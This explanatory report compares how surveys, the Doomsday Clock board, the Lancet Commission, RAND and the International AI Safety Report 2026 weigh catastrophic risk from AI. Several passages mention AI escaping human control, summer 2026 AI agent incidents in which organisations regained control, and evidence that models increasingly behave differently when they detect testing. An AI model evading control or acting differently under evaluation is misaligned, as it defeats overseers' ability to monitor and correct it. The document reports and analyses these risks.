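Respondents had little confidence in the institutions. Xinhua reports that AI and frontier technologies ranked 24th of 28 risks for preparedness, with 28th being the worst. Technology-driven concentration of power ranked 22nd, a cybersecurity breakdown 26th, and geoengineering disasters 27th.

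The first edition (United Nations, 2025), based on answers from more than 1,100 people in 2024, ranks all the risks by importance, a single score that combines likelihood and severity. Climate inaction led with 37.2 points. AI and frontier technologies came 17th with 31.0, just behind weapons of mass destruction with 31.1. Scores in the middle of the list were so close that another 1.6 points would have tied AI with large-scale war, in 10th place. A sharp rise in concern since then could therefore have moved AI up many places, though concern about war and other risks has risen too.

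The UN also asked the same respondents when each risk would have a significant negative impact on a substantial portion of humanity. For AI, 42% said 2025 to 2031, a larger share than for any other risk. IISD's *Inaugural report identifies AI, frontier tech as top risks in 2025-2031* put this result in its headline, which is easy to misread as ranking AI above all other dangers. AI came first only among dangers that respondents expected soon but had not yet seen. Misinformation scored low for those years because 84% thought it was already doing that much harm.

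The 2024 data also help explain the poor marks for preparedness. Respondents rated institutions separately on identifying each risk, reducing it and mitigating it.

Respondents thought institutions were about as bad at reducing and mitigating the risk from AI as they were with most other risks. They gave scores of 4.0 and 4.1, almost exactly the average for all 28 risks. They thought institutions were unusually bad at identifying the risk from AI, which they scored at 4.2, against an average of 4.7.

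A low rank for preparedness is a criticism of institutions and doesn't mean that respondents consider the risk especially dangerous. In 2024, respondents thought institutions were least prepared for a "space-based event", which they also considered the least important risk on the list.

### The British public

The Cabinet Office's *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness 2026* (2026) questioned 10,791 adults from online panels between 27 February and 11 May. For each of 15 hazards, from wildfires to war, respondents said how likely it was to affect their local area within two years and how much it would affect them personally if it did. The survey defined the local area as the area within 15 to 20 minutes' walk of home.

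AI is not one of the 15 hazards in the survey. The closest is a cyber attack on critical infrastructure, which 42% thought likely or very likely, up from 39% in 2025. A disruptive storm came first with 51%. Only 28% expected war to reach their area, but 68% said it would have a large or very large impact on them, the highest figure for any hazard. The hazards rank differently by likelihood and by impact, and the Cabinet Office publishes both rankings.

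Leaving AI out makes sense because the government uses the survey to plan advice to households about emergencies. A torch and three days' bottled water are useful in a power cut, whatever caused it, but not against harms such as unfair algorithms. The omission means the results don't show how much the public worries about AI.

Other research from the same spring suggests that many people do worry about AI. King's College London's *AI and the future of work* (2026) draws on an April survey of 2,000 people in the UK, in which 41% said they were afraid of AI and only 24% thought it was positive for humanity. *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), also from King's, reports that seven in ten were worried about AI's economic impacts and one in five thought it would create civil unrest. People in that last group might have had AI in mind when rating "rioting or looting"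 for the Cabinet Office. King's asked only about AI, so its results show how concerned people were about it, but not whether it worried them more or less than other risks such as floods.

### AI's rank by population and question

| Survey | Who answered | What they judged | Period | AI's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allianz, 2026 | 3,338 risk management experts | The most important concerns for companies | The year ahead | 2nd |
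| AXA, 2025 | 3,595 insurance experts | Risks to society | Five to ten years | 4th |
| United Nations, first edition | More than 1,100 people in government, business, academia and civil society | Likelihood and severity for the world, combined | Not fixed; a separate question covered timing | 17th of 28 |
| United Nations, 2026 | 1,300 people in government, business, civil society and the UN | How ready multilateral institutions are | The present | 24th of 28 (28th is least ready) |
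| Cabinet Office, 2026 | 10,791 UK adults | Likelihood in the local area, and personal impact | Two years | Not on the list |

Most rows differ in both who was surveyed and what they were asked, so the table alone can't show which difference moved AI up or down. Comparisons within a single survey are better for that.

AXA has asked experts and the public the same question. In an earlier edition of its survey, UK experts ranked AI and big data 5th and the UK public ranked it 10th, according to CIR Magazine's *AI and data rise on list of top risk concerns*. The public elsewhere in Europe did not rank it in the top ten.

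In the first UN survey, AI made the top ten in two of the seven regions: Eastern and South-Eastern Asia, and North Africa and Western Asia. It was not in the top ten in Europe and North America, where much of the public argument about AI catastrophe takes place.

The UN's respondents ranked AI 17th for importance but 1st for harm expected between 2025 and 2031. This 16-place gap between two questions put to the same people is larger than the gap between Allianz's risk managers and the UN's respondents.

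## AI in the Doomsday Clock statements

Unlike the surveys, the Doomsday Clock doesn't rank AI, so only the written statements show how the Bulletin's board sees it. In January 2026 the board counted AI among the "apocalyptic dangers" facing humanity, but described it almost entirely as making nuclear war, biological attack and disinformation more likely or worse.

### How the board sets the time

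The Science and Security Board has 18 members, with backgrounds ranging from diplomacy to nuclear science, and meets twice a year, according to UChicago News' *The Doomsday Clock, explained*. Its members consult colleagues in many fields and the Board of Sponsors, which includes Nobel laureates. The Bulletin announces the Clock's setting in late January.

The board doesn't use a formula to set the clock. John Mecklin, then the Bulletin's editor, told a sceptical blogger in January 2016 that the time was the best judgement of experts who know the subjects in detail, "not a numerical answer" from an equation. Scientific American's *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again* reports that he would not describe the procedure further because the Bulletin's policy is to keep the specifics private. Outsiders therefore don't know whether the members vote, how they settle disagreements, or whether some give nuclear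 war more weight than AI. The Bulletin has not published any weights or probabilities.

The board bases its decision partly on measurements. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Doomsday Clockwork* (2015), Kennette Benedict, who ran the Bulletin until early 2015, listed several that the board follows, including the number and types of nuclear weapons, the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere and the rate of sea level rise. The board also considers whether governments keep their agreements. Benedict compared the process to a doctor's diagnosis, which combines lab tests with what the patient says. None of the measurements on that list concerns AI, and AI has no measure equivalent to the number of warheads.

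Rachel Bronson told The Walrus that the members mainly ask whether humanity is safer or at greater risk than in earlier years. Each setting therefore depends on the one before it, back to the first in 1947. The artist Martyl Langsdorf designed that first Clock for a magazine cover and set it at seven minutes to midnight because, she said, "it looked good to my eye". So the direction of a move means much more than the time itself.

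The Clock can also miss short periods of extreme danger. It stayed at seven minutes to midnight during the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962. Benedict explained that too little was known at the time about the standoff or how it would end. The next year the Bulletin moved the hand back to 12 minutes because the US and the Soviet Union had installed a direct telephone line and signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests. Bronson said the board can change the time whenever it likes, but it chose not to when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, since it had already accounted for the rising tension. The AI agent incidents of summer 2026 also fell between two January announcements, so the current time doesn't reflect them.

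### From nuclear war to other technologies

On the Doomsday Clock, midnight originally meant nuclear war. Eugene Rabinowitch, editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, first moved the hand in 1949, from seven minutes to midnight to three, after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb. He decided when to move it until his death in 1973, when the Bulletin's board of directors took over, according to the Bulletin's *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*. The Science and Security Board grew out of that board after a reorganisation in 2008, according to the Bulletin's *Science and Security Board*.

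In 2007 the board decided to also consider dangers from climate change, developments in the life sciences, and "other emerging technologies". Midnight now stands for a global catastrophe caused by human-made technologies.

That is a looser idea than existential catastrophe. Benedict wrote that nuclear weapons and climate change could each destroy civilisation and leave the Earth largely uninhabitable. But when the blogger pressed Mecklin on climate change, Mecklin spoke of famines, droughts and mass migration, which civilisation could probably survive. The Bulletin has never defined midnight precisely, so it isn't clear whether it would include an AI disaster that killed a hundred million people and left everyone else to rebuild.

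AI falls under the emerging technologies the board added in 2007. For years, though, the digital danger the Bulletin stressed was false information. In 2018 the board pointed to the misuse of information technology and the vulnerability of democracies to disinformation. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A new abnormal* (2019), Bronson described a world in which fact was becoming indistinguishable from fiction. In 2020 the board named two existential dangers, nuclear war and climate change, and called "cyber-enabled information warfare" a threat multiplier that made it harder for society to respond to either. Much of what the board wrote about AI in 2026 follows the same reasoning.

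The Bulletin's history of the Clock has a short explanation for each move. The explanations since 2020 do not mention AI.

| Year | Time to midnight | Main reason in the Bulletin's short explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 100 seconds | Nuclear war and climate change, made worse by information warfare |
| 2023 | 90 seconds | Mostly the war in Ukraine |
| 2024 | 90 seconds | No move, so no explanation |
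| 2025 | 89 seconds | National leaders failed to change course |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | Aggressive and nationalistic major powers, and a failure of leadership |

ChatGPT came out two months before the 2023 Doomsday Clock announcement. The Clock moved by one second over the next two years, while AI became a subject of summits and new laws.

The short explanation for 2026 also leaves out AI, but the full statement discusses it at some length, and the press release lists "disruptive technologies like artificial intelligence" among the year's major factors, alongside nuclear weapons, biological security and the climate (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). Leaving AI out of a short explanation therefore doesn't mean that the board ignored it. The short explanations do suggest that AI was not the main reason for any of the three moves since ChatGPT's release.

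News coverage can give AI more prominence than the board does. The headline of PBS's *'Doomsday Clock' ticks closer to midnight amid threats from AI, climate change* (2026) puts AI first and nuclear war last. The opening paragraph of the board's statement lists the threats in nearly the reverse order: nuclear war, climate change, the misuse of biotechnology, and "the potential threat of artificial intelligence", the only one of the four it calls "potential".

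### AI in the 2026 statement

The 2026 statement has a main text of about three pages, followed by sections on nuclear weapons, climate change, biology and disruptive technologies. AI has one paragraph of its own in the main text and appears in several others. It also takes up most of the technology section, which then covers cuts to American science, conflict in space and missile defence.

The board first noted that people are using large language models (the systems behind chatbots) in critical processes even though the models still produce false information. It reported that this had caused public debate about the risks, but it did not describe a catastrophe that might result.

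The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists was most specific about AI's dangers when it discussed biology. Its board warned that AI could help someone design new pathogens that people have no effective defence against. It reported that AI tools can already design new proteins, both useful and harmful, and that similar models trained on genomes can design working viruses. There are few safeguards against misuse, and an attacker has the advantage of surprise. The board therefore concluded that the risk of harm from misused AI tools had grown over the past year, but it did not conclude this about AI in general.

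The board thought military uses of AI were fairly harmless in logistics and planning but potentially dangerous in decisions to use weapons, especially nuclear ones. The head of US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, had said that a human would always make the final decision but that AI might become part of the systems that advise on it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists replied that relying too heavily on "black-box systems", whose reasoning nobody can inspect, could be a serious danger even with a human in charge. But the section on nuclear weapons mentions AI only as one of several races between major powers, alongside settling the moon.

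Disinformation gets the most space in the technology section. The board expected AI to speed up the spread of false information and so make it harder for societies to deal with nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. It also criticised President Trump for sharing AI-generated videos about "medbeds", an imaginary medical treatment from a conspiracy theory.

In the biological, military and information cases, the direct cause of the catastrophe is something other than AI, such as a virus or a missile. The board treated AI as a "threat multiplier" in 2026, though it did not use that phrase. The Dutch intelligence services took much the same view in 2024.

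Neither the technology section nor the main text describes an AI takeover or any other loss of control. The nearest passage, on black-box systems, is about people trusting a machine too much, not about the machine acting against them. The board did call it "dangerous" that the Trump administration had put innovation ahead of safety when it revoked an earlier order on AI. But the board didn't explain what it feared would go wrong, so this may or may not be a worry about loss of control.

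The board did give a lot of space to one speculative danger, "mirror life", which doesn't exist yet. Nearly all living things use molecules of the same handedness, and some scientists have proposed building bacteria from the mirror-image versions. The board warned that a mirror bacterium could find enough nutrients to grow in many habitats and might resist both predators and immune systems. It could then spread through most ecosystems and cause widespread death among people, animals and plants. The board called this a potential existential threat to all life on Earth.

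The statement contains no comparable account of how AI might cause a catastrophe on its own. This may be because the board could draw on a detailed assessment of mirror life by 38 scientists from nine countries, who broadly agreed about what to do, while experts on AI are much more divided. That would be a reasonable ground for caution, though the board could have described the disagreement.

Two of the board's four recommendations in the main text involve AI. The board asked governments to reduce the chance that anyone uses AI to create biological threats, and it asked the US, Russia and China to discuss guidelines for military AI, particularly in nuclear command. It did not ask for measures to keep advanced non-military AI systems under control.

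### What Bulletin authors and the board's chair said later in 2026

The Bulletin's coverage of AI went further on nuclear war later in 2026. In October it published *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026), in which the psychologist Paul Slovic and the security researcher Herbert Lin argued that existing AI systems could help cause a nuclear war by reinforcing the blind spots of human judgement, speeding up a crisis and flooding leaders with information.

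Slovic and Lin's main evidence is an experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults read about an invented war with Iran. The US could win on the ground, or it could drop a nuclear bomb on a major city and end the war sooner, with no more American troops killed. Some participants read that the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians, and others read 2 million. Support for using it was 31.6% in the first group and 27.6% in the second, a drop of only four points for twenty times as many deaths. Slovic and Lin call this "psychic numbing", because people's feelings don't keep up with the number of victims.

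When the participants then saw both bombs side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, but support for using either one rose to 40%. Killing 100,000 people looked more acceptable when compared with killing 2 million.

All of the participants had accurate figures. If people misjudge a nuclear strike even when the facts are right, making AI more accurate won't be enough. Slovic and Lin imagine a military exercise in which an AI system correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official interprets the movement as possible preparations. The crisis may then get worse even though the system made no mistake. This argument would apply even to a transparent system that was always right, whereas in January the board had worried about opaque systems that people trust too much.

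But the experiment did not involve AI. It shows how members of the public judge casualties in a survey. The claim that a stream of AI-generated warnings would make a president's judgement worse is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. Slovic and Lin also mention a researcher who had recently left Anthropic with a warning about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They set this fear aside without arguing that it is wrong, because, they say, AI developers agree that superintelligence is not here yet, and a nuclear war doesn't require it.

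A meeting in Italy in July also linked AI to nuclear weapons. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War organised it (Dumont, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity*). About 200 people attended over three days, including Nobel laureates, AI experts, former heads of state and Catholic clergy (Catholic Culture, *Nobel laureates, Catholic prelates adopt Rome Declaration*). On 16 July, more than a dozen laureates signed a declaration in Rome calling for the world to "disarm the next arms race, both AI and nuclear" (Adibuah, 2026, *Experts, scholars sign Rome declaration for AI, nuclear disarmament*).

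The Bulletin covered the meeting, but the declaration was not a Bulletin document. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026) reported a warning that the "AI-nuke nexus" was rapidly eroding human control over existential decisions. Here "control" mostly means that people should make the decisions about nuclear weapons. An AI agent that escapes its developers would be a different problem, although both could happen at once. The signatories spoke of two arms races, which treats AI as a danger alongside nuclear weapons and not only as something that makes them more dangerous.

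Physicist Daniel Holz, who chairs the Science and Security Board and founded an existential risk laboratory at the University of Chicago, has described AI in more urgent terms than the board did in its statement. After the January announcement, he discussed human extinction from AI on Liron Shapira's show *Doom Debates*. In September he called AI an extremely urgent threat and compared its power to that of the atom, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *距“灭绝”仅85秒！末日时钟专家警告：AI就是这个时代的原子弹* ("Only 85 seconds from 'extinction'! Doomsday Clock expert warns: AI is the atomic bomb of this era", 2026).

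The Chinese report attributes the remarks to American media coverage of 25 September but doesn't name the outlet. The remarks have therefore been translated from English into Chinese and back, and Holz's exact words may have been milder or stronger. When the interviewer mentioned that some researchers put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 10%, Holz reportedly welcomed people finally being able to discuss such risks worldwide, which doesn't mean he accepted the figure.

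Holz was also speaking for himself. A board's statement tends to contain what most members can accept, so it could easily be more cautious than its chair. The summer's AI incidents also happened between the statement and his remarks. The next announcement, due in late January 2027, will show whether the rest of the board has moved toward his view.

### Objections to the Clock

Critics have long complained that the Clock combines dangers with very different timescales. A Scientific American blogger pointed out that a nuclear war could happen within hours, while melting the Greenland ice sheet would take a century or more even in the worst case. One minute on the Clock could therefore stand for anything from a day to a hundred years. AI adds to the problem because experts disagree about whether its worst dangers are a few years or many decades away.

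The Bulletin argues that the dangers are connected and that there is little point in ranking them. When asked whether nuclear weapons or climate change was the greater threat, Benedict said it was like standing in a burning house and arguing about whether smoke or a falling timber was the worse way to die. This is a good reason to work on both, but it is less helpful to a government or donor that has to divide a limited budget between them.

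The blogger also argued that the Clock measures only how worried the board is, and that stating the time to the minute gives a false impression of precision. Mecklin said he understood why people were tempted to treat the Clock as a calculation. Benedict wrote that it is "not a forecasting tool", and that the board studies existing trends and past events.

That reply is only partly convincing, because the board does talk about probability. It wrote in 2015 and 2016 that the probability of global catastrophe was "very high", and in 2025 that every second of delay increased it. Salon (2026) understandably described the Clock as an attempt to gauge the likelihood of a global catastrophe. But the board has never said what "very high" means or what period it covers. The phrase might describe a 5% or a 50% chance per decade, and no event short of catastrophe could show that the board was wrong.

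Another complaint is that the Clock has little room left to move toward midnight. In 2016, when it stood at three minutes, the blogger asked whether the board would eventually have to move it by seconds, and by 2020 the Bulletin was giving the time in seconds. The Bulletin moved the Clock 240 seconds after the first Soviet bomb test in 1949, but only one second after the events of 2024. If every second stood for the same amount of danger, the bomb test would have been 240 times as important as all the events of 2024 combined.

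The board explained in 2025 that, so close to midnight, a move of even one second should count as a sign of extreme danger. It can make ever smaller moves indefinitely, but their size will then depend on how much room is left as well as on how much worse the world has become. It would therefore be a mistake to read much into the size of the four-second move in 2026.

Some critics see the Clock as advocacy. Berezow (2018), in *Doomsday Watchers Gleeful that It's Two Minutes to Apocalypse*, called its warnings nonsense and noted that the Clock dates from 1947 and "we're still here". Survival is weaker evidence against the warnings than it seems. Even with a 1% chance of catastrophe every year since 1947, the chance of surviving all 79 years would be about 45% (0.99⁷⁹), and most people would consider that annual risk alarming.

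The charge of advocacy is partly true, and the Bulletin doesn't really hide it. Its president, Alexandra Bell, describes the Clock as "a call to action", according to UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026). But Benedict rejected the idea that the Clock served a political party's agenda. She wrote in 2015 that the Bulletin had moved the hand away from midnight almost as often as towards it, and as often under Republican presidents as under Democratic ones.

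"Almost as often" overstated how often the hand had moved back. By 2022 the Bulletin had moved it forward 16 times and back eight times, according to The Walrus. All three moves between 2015 and 2022 were forward, so the count when Benedict wrote must have been 13 to eight. After three more forward moves, it is now 19 to eight. This could mean the world has become more dangerous, the board has become more inclined to warn, or both.

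An organisation that wants to prompt action also has a reason to choose dangers for which it can recommend something specific. It can ask three governments to hold talks about nuclear command systems, but it is less obvious what it should ask for on loss of control. That may be another reason the January statement does not mention the subject.

### Why nobody can calculate AI's share of the 85 seconds

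No one can say how many of the 85 seconds are due to AI, partly because they measure the time remaining, which shrinks as the danger grows. Someone could instead try to divide up the distance the hands have moved, but they would have to choose a starting point. The distance is 335 seconds from the original setting of seven minutes to midnight, and 935 seconds from the 1991 setting of 17 minutes, the furthest the clock has ever been from midnight.

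Although the four-second move in 2026 covers a single year, the board did not divide the seconds among nuclear weapons, AI and the other dangers on its list. It blamed the move on a failure of leadership, which affects all of them. A member who was mainly worried about the end of nuclear treaties and a member who was mainly worried about AI could both have supported 85 seconds.

Even a full set of probabilities might not show what share of the danger comes from AI, because the dangers interact. Suppose the yearly chance of a nuclear war is 1% without AI in military systems and 1.5% with it, and that AI cannot cause a catastrophe in any other way. Removing AI would cut the danger by a third, and removing nuclear weapons would cut it by 100%. These shares add up to 133% because both include the extra half a percentage point, which requires AI and nuclear weapons together.

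Classifying dangers by what kills people would put all of the 1.5% under nuclear risk and none under AI, while asking what would happen without AI would attribute a third of it to AI. Risk budgets include a figure for AI, so anyone preparing one has to decide how to count such overlaps. The board has never had to make that decision because it publishes only the total.

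## Scientific assessments of catastrophic risk

The Bulletin's board publishes one clock time for all the dangers it considers. Scientific reviewers usually use published evidence to assess each danger separately. This works well for asteroids, because geologists can date and count their craters, but badly for AI, which has never caused a global catastrophe.

Reviewers have approached the problem in at least three ways. A *Lancet* study of October 2026 used forecasters' probabilities. Analysts at the research organisation RAND declined in 2024 to give a probability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* looked for early signs of trouble in existing AI systems.

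### The Lancet Commission's 17 threats

The medical journal The Lancet announced its Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health in December 2022, and the commissioners launched their report in Berlin on 11 October 2026. According to *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026), the commission's chairs are Natalia Kanem, a former head of the UN Population Fund, and Christopher Murray, who directs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) in Seattle.

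The World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* explains that the commissioners count as threats the largest causes of future health loss that policy can still change, which puts obesity on the same list as nuclear war. They compare threats using the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. For each threat, they estimate the DALYs lost between 2025 and 2100 in a plausible worst future and a plausible best one. The difference is the "amenable burden", the part that policy could affect.

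Murray told an IHME podcast that the commissioners built the two futures by looking at the best and worst that countries had done over the past 35 years or so and asking what would happen if the whole world followed either path. Obesity, for example, has risen only a little in some countries and soared in others. Murray prefers a range like this to a single forecast because governments may react to a forecast and make it wrong.

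Obesity has the largest amenable burden, at 23.1 billion DALYs, or about 46 Covid pandemics. Low educational attainment comes second with 16.1 billion, and income inequality is next. Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, lists 12 more threats that each exceed a billion:

- air pollution, smoking, high alcohol use and high blood pressure
- antimicrobial resistance and naturally occurring pandemics
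- childhood malnutrition, poor mental health and unhealthy ageing
- climate change, conventional war and the collapse of international health aid

The other two threats are malicious use of AI, including to make biological weapons, and a nuclear war followed by famine. The commissioners put these at the top of their pyramid of threats for their "extinction potential" before 2100. Asteroids and supervolcanoes could in theory kill everyone too, but the commissioners thought them too unlikely this century to include. They also left out mirror life because nobody has made it yet and they thought it too early to quantify the danger.

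News reports stressed both the scale of the danger and its low probability. bdnews24.com's *Nuclear conflict, malicious AI use could threaten humanity’s survival by 2100* (2026) attributes the word "apocalypse" to an editorial that The Lancet published with the study. At the launch, Kanem referred more cautiously to a "non-zero risk of human extinction". That phrase could describe a chance of one in a million or one in ten, so judging the risk requires knowing where the numbers came from.

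### Where the Lancet figures for AI came from

The commission usually projects the best or worst national record onto the world, but this method doesn't work for AI because no country has lived through an AI catastrophe. Murray said the commission could not build a statistical model for nuclear war either, though it did some modelling based on near misses.

A near-miss calculation estimates the risk of nuclear war from a historical count of the occasions on which one nearly began and a judgement of how likely each was to lead to war. Suppose historians count 12 such occasions in 80 years and judge that each had a 1 in 100 chance of leading to war. That gives 12 × 0.01 / 80, or 0.15% a year, and about an 11% chance of war over the 75 years to 2100. If each occasion had only a 1 in 1,000 chance, the risk over the same 75 years falls to about 1%.

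The commissioners had even less evidence on AI, so they turned to published estimates by experts, ordinary citizens and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Anderson traces the figures to a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 subject experts. The superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.4%, and the AI specialists at 3%.

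On AI, the Lancet study relies on an opinion survey. That survey suits this purpose better than the World Economic Forum's because its forecasters estimated the probability of a defined outcome by a defined date. But the two groups' estimates differ by a factor of more than seven, and nobody can check which is closer. Superforecasters' good records don't include forecasts of human extinction, because nobody has ever scored one.

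The figures were also four years old when the commissioners published them. Individual estimates can be far higher. Anderson notes that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave an estimate of more than 10% for the next decade alone. One person's estimate doesn't show that the specialists of 2022 have changed their minds, but it would be worth asking the same questions again.

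The number also doesn't match the threat. As Anderson reports them, the estimates are for extinction caused by AI, which need not involve a terrorist or a hostile state, while the commission's threat is *malicious use*. If a forecaster was mostly thinking of an AI system that escapes human control, the forecast is little evidence about the risk from bioweapons.

None of the 17 threats is an AI system that does harm without a malicious user. But in a June interview, Stanford Medicine's *Christopher Murray on the Global Burden of Disease* (2026), Murray named loss of control as a separate danger, along with AI manipulation of systems such as hospitals. He called alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) the one that is "really hard", because laboratories feel unable to slow down while they compete with China.

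The Lancet commissioners also list AI-made bioweapons under AI and limit their pandemic entry to natural outbreaks. British officials instead treat AI-designed pathogens as a link between AI and biological attack, and the Bulletin's statement puts them under biology. AI's place at the top of the commissioners' pyramid is therefore partly a result of how they sorted the causes.

The commission took AI seriously before most health institutions did. When the commission began, IHME (2022) listed pandemics, climate change, conflict and several other threats, and allowed for new ones, but did not mention AI. Murray recalls that policy makers "just laughed at us" when the commissioners raised AI-designed bioweapons about three years ago.

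### Whether 1% or 10% matters

In the June interview, Murray said it probably does not matter whether the chance of extinction from AI is 1%, 5% or 10%, because any of these is a reason to take the risk seriously. That is a fair answer to people who want to ignore the risk, but the difference does matter when comparing AI with the other risks on the list, as the commission's own unit shows.

If extinction cost each of the 8 billion people now alive 40 years of healthy life, the total loss would be 320 billion DALYs, more than the 246 billion that the commissioners forecast for all disease and injury between 2025 and 2100. Multiplying that total by the chance of extinction gives an expected loss that can be compared with those from the other threats.

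| Chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | Expected loss in DALYs | Nearest comparison on the Lancet list |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (superforecasters) | 1.3 billion | Just over the one-billion threshold |
| 1% | 3.2 billion | Well below low educational attainment |
| 3% (AI specialists) | 9.6 billion | Over half of low educational attainment |
| 5% | 16 billion | Level with low educational attainment (16.1 billion) |
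| 10% | 32 billion | Above obesity (23.1 billion) |

Raising the assumed probability of extinction from AI from 1% to 10% moves AI from a modest entry to the largest on the list. This calculation is rough, and the commissioners did not make it themselves. It leaves out AI disasters that stop short of extinction. It also compares the whole expected loss from AI with only the part of the loss from obesity that policy could remove, although policy could probably not remove all of the danger from AI. It gives no weight to people who would never be born, which is the most important limitation for a longtermist.

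Murray says the main message is how many very large threats there are, not their order, and the commissioners don't present the list as a ranking for policy. That reading is sensible, but a health minister with a fixed budget will still look at the order.

### RAND's assessment for the US government

Under the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of December 2022, the US Secretary of Homeland Security must report to Congress on dangers that could seriously set back civilisation worldwide. The report must include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years. It must also estimate the likelihood and consequences of each of the most concerning threats separately, but only "where reasonably feasible and credible", which allows analysts to legally omit some of these estimates.

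The law does not name AI, but it covers "intentional or accidental threats" from emerging technologies. Its definition of existential risk is narrower than Toby Ord's because it includes only human extinction.

*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reviews six hazards, with different specialists responsible for each. The Department of Homeland Security and FEMA commissioned the report from a research centre that RAND runs, but its conclusions are not official government opinion.

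| Hazard | Likelihood | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid about 3 km across | Once in about 10 million years | A geological record and observations of nearby objects |
| Supervolcano | Once in about 15,000 years | Clear evidence of past eruptions; their global effects are less certain |
| Climate change | Less than 1% for warming above 4°C | Good near-term temperature predictions; uncertain tipping points |
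| Nuclear war | From negligible to over 80% this century, depending on who is estimating | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so |
| Pandemic | No figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, little for accidents and engineered pathogens |
| AI | No figure; "deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

Willis and colleagues give two reasons for the blank in the last row. Events and models provide hardly any evidence, and the likelihood also depends on decisions people have yet to make about how to build and use AI systems.

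Dependence on human decisions can't alone explain why the analysts gave no estimate for AI. They say that nuclear war also depends on human decisions, yet they reported that published estimates for it range from "negligible to over 80%". They could have reported a range for AI too, since Ord's 1 in 10 and the tournament's 0.4% and 3% were public by then. That range, 0.4% to 10%, would have been narrower than the one for nuclear war. The analysts may have thought the AI estimates were not credible enough to repeat, and the law allows them to omit estimates for that reason.

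They wrote that AI amplifies the risks from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They added that it might destabilise governments, economies and infrastructure, and might lead to "human disempowerment", in which people lose their influence over events. Their diagram of the hazards shows "AI's effects on existing risks" separately from "unaligned artificial general intelligence", meaning a highly capable system whose goals conflict with people's. That same year, the Dutch intelligence services accepted only AI's effects on existing risks.

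Willis and colleagues also expected the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes to stay constant or fall over the next decade, and the risk from the other four hazards to grow because of human activity. They could not say how much the risk from AI would grow.

Their list of possible remedies includes ways to improve response and recovery, such as stockpiling food before a nuclear war, for every hazard except AI. For AI they wrote "not applicable", because nobody knew what form a disaster would take. Two years later, however, the British government was working on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

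The evidence has also changed, because RAND's analysts wrote before the AI agent incidents of summer 2026. Those incidents don't yield a probability of catastrophe, but the phrase "little empirical evidence" describes what was available in 2024. Congress may not get a new assessment until December 2033, because the law requires one only every ten years. That interval is fine for supervolcanoes but far too long for AI. The political scientist Roger Pielke, in *Global Existential Risks*, called the assessment well done but wanted updates every year or two.

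Pielke instead emphasized that RAND did not identify climate change as an existential risk. RAND's climate chapter discusses a threshold of 25% of the population dying, or about 2 billion people, and finds no published study that suggests a single event on that scale. The Lancet commissioners, by contrast, list climate change as a "major catastrophic" threat, which they define as one causing the loss of a billion DALYs. At 40 healthy years lost per death, 2 billion deaths would amount to 80 billion DALYs, so the word "catastrophic" covers harms that differ by a factor of 80.

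### A review of AI alone

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, summarises research and leaves policy to governments, as the IPCC's assessments do. It doesn't compare AI with any other hazard. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, more than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries nominated members of its advisory panel.

The International AI Safety Report sorts the risks into three groups: malicious use, malfunctions, and wider effects on society such as lost jobs. It places loss of control under malfunctions, which can happen without a malicious user. The Lancet list leaves out this case.

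The report does not estimate the probability of loss of control, and it notes that experts disagree widely about how likely it is. RAND's summary does little more than this, but this report also breaks the danger into questions that researchers can study now, including whether AI systems have the abilities they would need to escape human control and whether they show any tendency to use them. For example, researchers can test whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested, and the report describes evidence that this has become more common.

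The report said in February that existing systems lacked the capabilities to bring about a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working for long periods without supervision. The summer's incidents came later and are a reason to read that assessment of AI capabilities with its date in mind. They don't refute it, because the report defines loss of control as a situation with no clear way to regain control, and the organisations involved did regain it.

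Even a long list of early signs doesn't establish how likely a disaster is, because nobody knows how many of the signs a disaster requires or how quickly the missing ones could appear. A government can use the list to decide what to monitor, but not to decide whether to worry more about AI than about a pandemic.

### What a missing number means

On RAND's figure, the chance of a supereruption by 2100 is about 0.5%, slightly above the superforecasters' 0.4% for extinction from AI. Yet the Lancet commissioners left supervolcanoes out as too unlikely. The two positions are compatible because a supereruption would not necessarily cause human extinction. Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years, so at one supereruption every 15,000 years, our species has survived about 20. AI reviewers have no such record to draw on, because there have been no past cases of AI systems more capable than people.

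With no such record, reviewers can reach very different conclusions from similar evidence. A study described in *Four new horsemen of an apocalypse?* compares AI with solar storms, pandemics and supervolcanoes. It finds AI the hardest of the four to predict but concludes that AI probably poses the highest risk. RAND's analysts also found AI exceptionally uncertain and did not rank it. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* avoids much of the difficulty by limiting its AI chapter to military decision-making, a much narrower subject with more definite scenarios.

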